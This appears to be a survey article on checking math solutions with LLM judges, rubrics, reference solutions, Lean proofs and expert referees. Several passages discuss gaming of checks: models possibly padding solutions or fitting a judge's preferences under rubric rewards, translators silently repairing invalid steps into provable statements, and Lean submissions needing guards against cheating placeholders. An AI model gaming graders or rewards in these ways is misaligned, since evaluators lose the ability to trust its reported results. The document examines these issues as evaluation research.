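RealMath-Eval's main result is about solutions written by students, while IMO-Bench contains only solutions written by models. Within RealMath-Eval, Gemini 3 Pro's exact agreement with expert marks was 30 points higher on solutions by models than on those by students, so it clearly matters who wrote the solutions.

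Exact agreement is also harder in one study than in the other because the scales differ. The student examples carry up to 14 points, awarded step by step. Olympiad marks go up to 7, and Luong and colleagues note that most solutions get either 0 to 2 points or 5 to 7. A judge can place a proof in the right group without getting the exact mark, and a judge limited to 0, 1, 6 and 7 can't give any mark from 2 to 5. When Grayzel required three cheap judges to agree before passing a proof, they passed 45 that the experts had failed. The experts had given 4 or 5 points to 32 of those proofs, and the judges had to round these marks to 1 or 6.

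Probably the most important difference is that RealMath-Eval compares marks for single answers, while the correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 are between averages over 30 problems. Suppose that a grader's error on each solution has a standard deviation of 2 points out of 7 and that the errors are independent. The error in an average over 30 solutions then has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.37 points, which is 5% of full marks. The 14 models' average scores on the advanced problems have a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points, so even a grader this inaccurate would have an expected correlation of about 0.95.

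The correlation also depends heavily on one model. Gemini Deep Think's 65.7% accounts for about 60% of the variance in those 14 scores, so a grader could achieve a high correlation largely by recognising that this model's proofs were much better than the rest. Luong and colleagues' grader may well be better than the one in this calculation, but we can't tell from the correlation.

Their results for single solutions are closer to those of RealMath-Eval. On IMO-GradingBench, judges sorted proofs into four categories without a reference solution or guidelines, and the best judge, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. The lack of a reference accounts for some of the difference, but the grader that had one also made serious mistakes. It tended to give marks that were too high, and it missed the error in a proof that inferred B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C. It also marked an unfamiliar solution entirely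 wrong because a lemma omitted one condition, although the expert had given that solution 6 points. Luong and colleagues therefore recommend using the grader to compare models and having humans check individual marks.

### Tests of newer judges

Later models have done fairly well on the simpler question of whether a proof passes. In Grayzel's test, the judges received a reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 85.5% of the 200 proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%, with kappas of about 0.68 and 0.65. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% agreement over four runs, at about a hundredth of the cost of Claude Opus 4.7.

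The choice of judge still needs testing on each new set of solutions. Of Grayzel's three cheap judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest kappa on the full 1,000 proofs and Gemma-4-31B the lowest. On 435 proofs that Ma and colleagues had collected from other models, the order reversed. The effect of combining the judges did carry over. On the 1,000 proofs, the experts accepted 74% of those that a majority of the judges passed and 86% of those that all three passed. But requiring all three to agree also missed more good proofs, passing 78% of them instead of 91%.

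Assigning the right number of points remains harder. Ospanov and colleagues gave judges a reference solution and a marking scheme for their planted errors, and every judge had a weighted kappa below 0.70, compared with 0.76 between the two experts. Even after a majority vote over 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro's marks were 1.4 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were 0.6 too low. DeepSeek's marks were also about 0.8 points too low in Grayzel's test, so the model may consistently mark too low.

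Ospanov and colleagues reduced some of these errors by having the judge first write a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The judge then rates how fair the justifications are over repeated rounds, giving more attention to marks that look promising or that it has rarely examined. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its bias from 1.4 points to 0.3. DeepSeek barely improved, and the test covers only 48 solutions to six problems.

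Even a low error rate can matter when few solutions are valid, as with research-level proofs. In *LemmaBench* (2026), models tried to prove 240 lemmas from recent papers, and a judge model accepted between 7% and 12.3% of the proofs, depending on the model that wrote them. Mathematicians read 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed 67% to 83%. If the judge accepts 10% of all proofs and three quarters of those are valid, it wrongly accepts only about 3% of the invalid ones. But because most of the proofs are invalid, these errors still make up a quarter of everything it accepts.

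## When another check does the job better

A template takes expert time to write and can lead graders to misjudge a solution its author didn't foresee, so it's worth writing only where it works better than the alternatives. A judge model can grade the reasoning without a reference, a program can check a formal proof, and experts can read the solution themselves.

### A judge that has only the answer

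The evidence on whether a judge needs a template is mixed. On one set of olympiad proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues' milestone rubrics cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by nearly half. Zheng and colleagues got the opposite result on ReasoningMath-Plus, where their judge, Gemini-3-Pro, agreed better with people when given only the final answer (weighted kappa of 0.608) than when given the skeleton (0.436).

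The answer-only judge is a reference-free grader. It decides whether each step is correct, necessary and logically consistent, and its score is the share of steps it accepts. It also compares the solution's answer with the stored one. If they differ, it is prompted to recheck the steps for an error it may have missed.

The human marks, which give up to 7 points for covering the skeleton and 3 for a correct answer, are not a neutral test of the two judges. The 7 points should favour the judge that had the skeleton, so its worse result is surprising. The 3 points probably favour the other judge, because its second look at solutions with wrong answers tends to lower their scores, as the human marks do, whereas the skeleton score ignores whether the answer is correct. About 47% of the solutions had correct answers, so the 3 points alone would give the human marks a standard deviation of 1.5 out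 of 10.

The scoring formula probably matters even more. It can deduct up to 8 points for an unexpected length and an early error, while people deducted at most 3 points in total. The flawless ten-step solution from the earlier example scored 7, but people would give it 9 or 10 and the answer-only judge would give it 10. Such a consistent gap lowers weighted kappa but not correlation. Zheng and colleagues report almost the same correlation with human marks for both judges, 0.64 with the skeleton and 0.639 without it. The answer-only judge ranked the solutions somewhat better by two other measures, but its lead was largest in kappa.

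This is therefore weak evidence against templates in general. A fairer test would run the same judge with and without the skeleton, combine its verdicts the same way both times, and compare them with human marks that include no points for the answer. The skeletons would also have to be good, but the example Zheng and colleagues print consists mostly of strategies.

The result does show how few resources a reference-free grader can need. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Gemini's answer-only verdicts for about 33,000 solutions. The model reached a kappa of 0.568 without a skeleton, so it can grade solutions to a new problem as soon as someone supplies the answer.

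But the answer-only prompt can produce false positives, because the judge re-examines a solution only if its answer is wrong. The prompt's score also ignores omissions, as the skeleton score does, so a solver who writes two true statements and then guesses the right answer could get 10 out of 10.

### How the rubric reward model works

Mang and colleagues found that a rubric did help a small judge. They built what they call a rubric reward model in four stages:

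1. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve 10,000 problems and dropped those it got wrong, which left about 9,000.
2. Gemini wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. The prompt contained the problem but no reference solution. It asked for criteria that would fit any valid method and that named specific actions, such as citing the theorem that justifies the conclusion.
3. Gemini and a weaker model wrote several solutions to each problem, and Gemini scored them from 0 to 10 with the rubrics. People checked 1,320 of these scores and found 12 too high and 7 too low.
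4. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce the scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reward in the second phase was 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score|/10.

The finished model reads a problem, its rubric and a solution, then writes an analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10. Mang and colleagues compared it with two graders that had no rubric. One was a process reward model, which scores individual steps. The other was a plain verifier, a small Qwen model that was given descriptions of the researchers' six kinds of false positive and asked whether the solution contained any.

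They used F1 to measure how well each grader detected false positives. F1 is high only if the grader flags most of the false positives and few sound solutions. They chose the cut-off that worked best for each of the two graders that give scores, which in both cases meant flagging every solution below a perfect score.

| Grader | Rubric | F1 for detecting false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model (7 billion parameters) | No | 0.381 |
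| Plain verifier (4 billion) | No | 0.549 |
| Rubric reward model (4 billion) | Yes | 0.693 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | about 0.85 |

The last row comes from a separate test, in which people checked Gemini's verdicts on solutions with correct answers. Gemini had the stored answer and the list of six faults, but no rubric. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered unsound, along with 93 that they considered sound, which gives an F1 of 0.85 for detecting unsound solutions. (Mang and colleagues report 0.90, but for recognising sound ones.) The two tests may have used different solutions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a strong judge without a rubric can beat a small judge with one.

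The small graders' F1 scores are also less impressive than they look. If 38% of the solutions were false positives, as in one of the samples people read, a program that flagged every solution would score 0.55, the same as the plain verifier.

The rubric reward model had another advantage over the verifier because it was trained on scores from a stronger model, Gemini. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of this teacher. They say a controlled comparison would cost too much because scoring every step would take about 200 Gemini calls per problem. But Gemini had already scored whole solutions with the rubrics. Scoring them again without rubrics would have taken about as many calls as the first scoring, and a small model trained on the new scores would have provided a fair comparison.

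### Using the score as a training reward

Mang and colleagues then trained a second copy of the small Qwen model from their earlier experiment, using the rubric reward model's score as the reward. The first copy, rewarded only for correct final answers, had solved 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems with sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts. The second solved 62.6%, or about eleven more of the thirty problems.

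Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which reasoning was sound. It had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores for training the reward model, so the copy trained with rubric rewards might have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly. The human checks showed no sign of this. Gemini wrongly accepted 1 of 153 unsound solutions from that copy and 8 of 152 from the answer-only copy. If these rates also held for the AIME attempts, Gemini's mistakes would have helped the answer-only copy more.

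In the same human checks, though, 38% of the correct answers that people read from the answer-only copy had unsound reasoning, compared with 33% from the copy with rubric rewards. A difference this small could be due to chance. Rubric rewards apparently helped the model find a sound solution to many more problems, given enough attempts, but they made the reasoning behind a given correct answer only slightly more trustworthy, if at all.

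Mang and colleagues also report 71% fewer miracle steps (50 instead of 175), which are unexplained jumps to a correct result. This count excludes solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Training pushes the model towards high rubric scores, so some solutions may have dropped out of the count while still flawed. Of the solutions that the rubric reward model itself scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were false positives.

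The model's solutions also became longer during training. The researchers argue that the model was not padding them to earn reward, because longer solutions were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). But padding could produce the same correlation, since it adds length without improving the argument. Harder problems could too, because they need longer solutions and lead to more mistakes. A better check would compare the lengths and rubric scores of solutions to the same problem.

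### When a reference helps a judge

A reference seems to help weak judges most. With a reference solution, Grayzel's cheap judges matched the expensive ones. In another 2026 study, which Grayzel cites, the judges had no reference, and the cheap ones were about 10% less accurate than the best. Grayzel attributes this to the reference doing work the judge would otherwise have to do.

A rubric is also necessary when the mark has to follow a fixed scale. A strong judge may find the mistake in a proof, but it can't work out from the mathematics alone that a lemma is worth 2 points out of 7. This may explain why rubrics helped Gemini 2.5 Pro so much with partial credit on olympiad problems.

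A reference solution can make grading worse when the judge is strong and the task is simpler. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a language model that had the instructor's solution and sometimes marked students down for taking a very different approach. The model often found real mistakes, but took off more marks for them than the teaching assistants did. Graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same mark for solution quality 86.7% of the time, while the model matched the graduate assistants' marks 67.3% of the time. On one part that built on earlier parts of the same problem, the model's agreement with both groups fell to 33.3%, while the two groups agreed with each other 93.3% of the time.

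### What a formal proof guarantees

Nobody has to judge whether a formal proof is convincing. In Lean, a programming language and the most widely used proof assistant in this field, people and models can write theorems and their proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows the rules of logic. The lower bound from the earlier example would become the theorem that x + 4/x ≥ 4 for every real number x > 0. Proofs by calculus, by the inequality of means or by completing the square would all pass. A table of values would fail, as would the equal-terms argument, because its author would first have to prove a false rule.

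The kernel doesn't need a reference solution, so it can check proofs of problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collected problems. All were open in August 2026, so nobody could have written templates for them in advance. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture six times over several runs, using what seem to be three distinct arguments, and the checker accepted all six disproofs.

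The benchmark also has to guard against cheating. A program called Comparator compiles each submission in isolation and accepts it only if it meets three conditions:

- It proves exactly the same statement as the benchmark's own copy, with the same definitions.
- It assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a placeholder that lets an author leave a proof unfinished.
- The whole proof passes the kernel again from the beginning.

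Anyone who relies on the verdict still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment, but not the model that wrote the proof.

In the official test, each model had one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, for $218 and $247, and four other models resolved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 solved problems as of October 29, 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month.

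### The risk of mistranslation

The kernel guarantees only the formal statement, which may differ from the question someone meant to ask. Suppose a translator declares x in the example above to be a natural number instead of a real number. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 4/3 equals 1. The inequality still holds, and a model could prove it by checking the first few values of x. The kernel would accept this proof, although the proof doesn't cover x = 1.5.

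Research problems can also be ambiguous before anyone translates them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One problem used the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third remains open.

Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, 50 of the 68 statements came from an open-source library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed each one. Comparing statements is far less work than writing a template, because the reviewer only has to understand the question.

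Checking a solution written in ordinary prose is riskier, because a translator has to convert the steps as well as the problem. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) tested how reliably AI systems do this. A language model slightly changed each of 12,784 steps from correct solutions to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate program tried to prove or refute each translation. If the program could prove the translation of an invalid step, the translator had silently corrected the mistake.

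All four specialised translators often did this. In one example, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version replaced 45 with 51. The translator declared x to be a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became vacuously true.

Goedel, the specialised translator that handled correct steps best, was also the most likely to repair invalid steps on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training translators to produce statements that Lean can prove. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired invalid steps much less often. The test detects only translations that turn a false step into a true one or the reverse, so it may miss other unfaithful translations.

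Even with a perfect translation, a program that supplies the proof of each step can show that the solver's claims are correct, but not that the solver had an argument for them. The earlier solution that states x + 4/x ≥ 4 without an argument would pass, because the bound is true and the program would find its own proof. A template that requires the solver to show the bound would catch the omission, at least if the judge enforces it.

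### What formal proof leaves out

When a model writes its own proof in Lean, nobody has to translate the steps, but a failure is hard to interpret. The model may have had no valid idea, or it may have had a good one that it couldn't formalise within the budget. Some standard theorems are missing from Lean's mathematical library, so a model that needs one has to prove it first. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore think that their scores may substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability. The model also gets no partial credit, even for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem.

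Some questions don't fit the format. One problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* asks for the smallest number of colours needed for a certain colouring of the plane. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the researchers had to replace the question with three conjectures, one for each value. Epoch AI runs a separate benchmark of open problems that doesn't use Lean because, according to *About FrontierMath*, it wanted to include problems that are hard to formalise today.

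That benchmark uses problems whose solution is an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy for a program to test. Checking the answer can be enough here, because a graph with the required property proves that such a graph exists, however the solver found it. Writing the program is still difficult. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the test programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

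A checker for a simpler formal language can give more detailed feedback than a pass or fail. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use a language that a short prompt can explain in full. Their checker tolerates small slips in notation and reports the first substantive error, so it can distinguish a bad plan from a good plan with a faulty step. Results can differ greatly from answer-only scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME but solved only 6% of the problems in one of their proof-writing tasks in abstract logic, while o3 solved 22%.

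### Expert referees

Experts can judge mathematics that nobody has formalised, as well as qualities that a proof checker doesn't assess. First Proof, a nonprofit project, uses expert referees to test AI systems on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. In its third round, described in *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems that they had solved in at most 12 pages, and the organisers selected ten. Five AI systems each got one attempt at every problem, without human help. Referees reviewed the solutions double-blind and gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting the earlier work that a solution relies on).

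According to First Proof (2026), the project's press release of October 14, each system had 24 hours. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University and marked the results over two days. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds that each solution had two or three referees and that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5.

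Negative marks discourage a system from submitting low-confidence proofs. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system whose proof has probability p of being correct can expect 2p − 1 points. Declining to answer earns 0, so submitting raises the expected score only if p is above one half. Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems.

| System | Main models | Correct solutions, out of 10 |
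|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, software that has several models work on a problem, cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra differed by two solutions on only ten problems, so another set of problems could easily reverse their order. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web, but Siege and Humanize could not.

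With separate marks, reviewers recorded faults that a single verdict on correctness would have hidden. They found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's ten. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. Lean would not have detected either problem, and a template would have detected them only if it included items for citation and clarity.

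But human reading is slow. Siege's five missing answers left at most 45 solutions to review. With two or three referees per solution, that makes 90 to 135 reviews, or three to five per person. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the judgments are subjective and that experts have to repeat the work for every new system, but a template or a formal statement can be reused for any number of solutions.

The developers of a later system, Ansatz, ran into this limitation when they tested it on the same ten problems without a panel of referees. They had a language model compare its results with the published answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes the grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs. First Proof has published the human solutions and all the referee reports, so somebody could now write templates for these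 problems and use them to check the reasoning of later systems.

Results from different panels are also hard to compare. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining First Proof's second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking scheme changed.

### Choosing a check

The number of solutions largely determines whether a template is worth writing. Suppose that an expert needs t hours to write and test a template, r hours to read one solution without it, and c hours to check one with it. For n solutions to the same problem, the template saves time if

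n(r − c) > t

If writing a template takes six hours, and grading a solution takes half an hour without it and six minutes with it, the template saves time overall from the sixteenth solution. These times are illustrative, but they show why a template rarely makes sense for a problem with three solutions to grade and often does for one with a thousand. A judge model further reduces the expert's time per solution, but someone has to test it against expert marks first.

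No study has compared all of these methods on the same solutions, so the recommendations below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Type of problem | Number of solutions | Stakes | Recommended check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the result matters, or the answer is an object that a program can test | Any | Any | Check the answer alone |
| Word problem or routine calculation | Thousands | Low to moderate | Equation template, or the same problem with new numbers |
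| Contest problem with a known answer | A few per problem | Low | Strong reference-free judge |
| Contest problem or proof, to compare models | Dozens or more per problem | Moderate | Template and a tested judge model |
| Contest problem, as a training reward | Millions in total | Moderate | Small judge with rubrics, plus regular human reading of samples |
| Exam answer that affects a student's grade | A class or more | High | Template and a human marker, with a judge model as a second reader at most |
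| Theorem that Lean's library can express | Any | High | Formal proof, after an expert has checked the statement |
| Research result that is hard to formalise | A few | High | Two or more expert referees |
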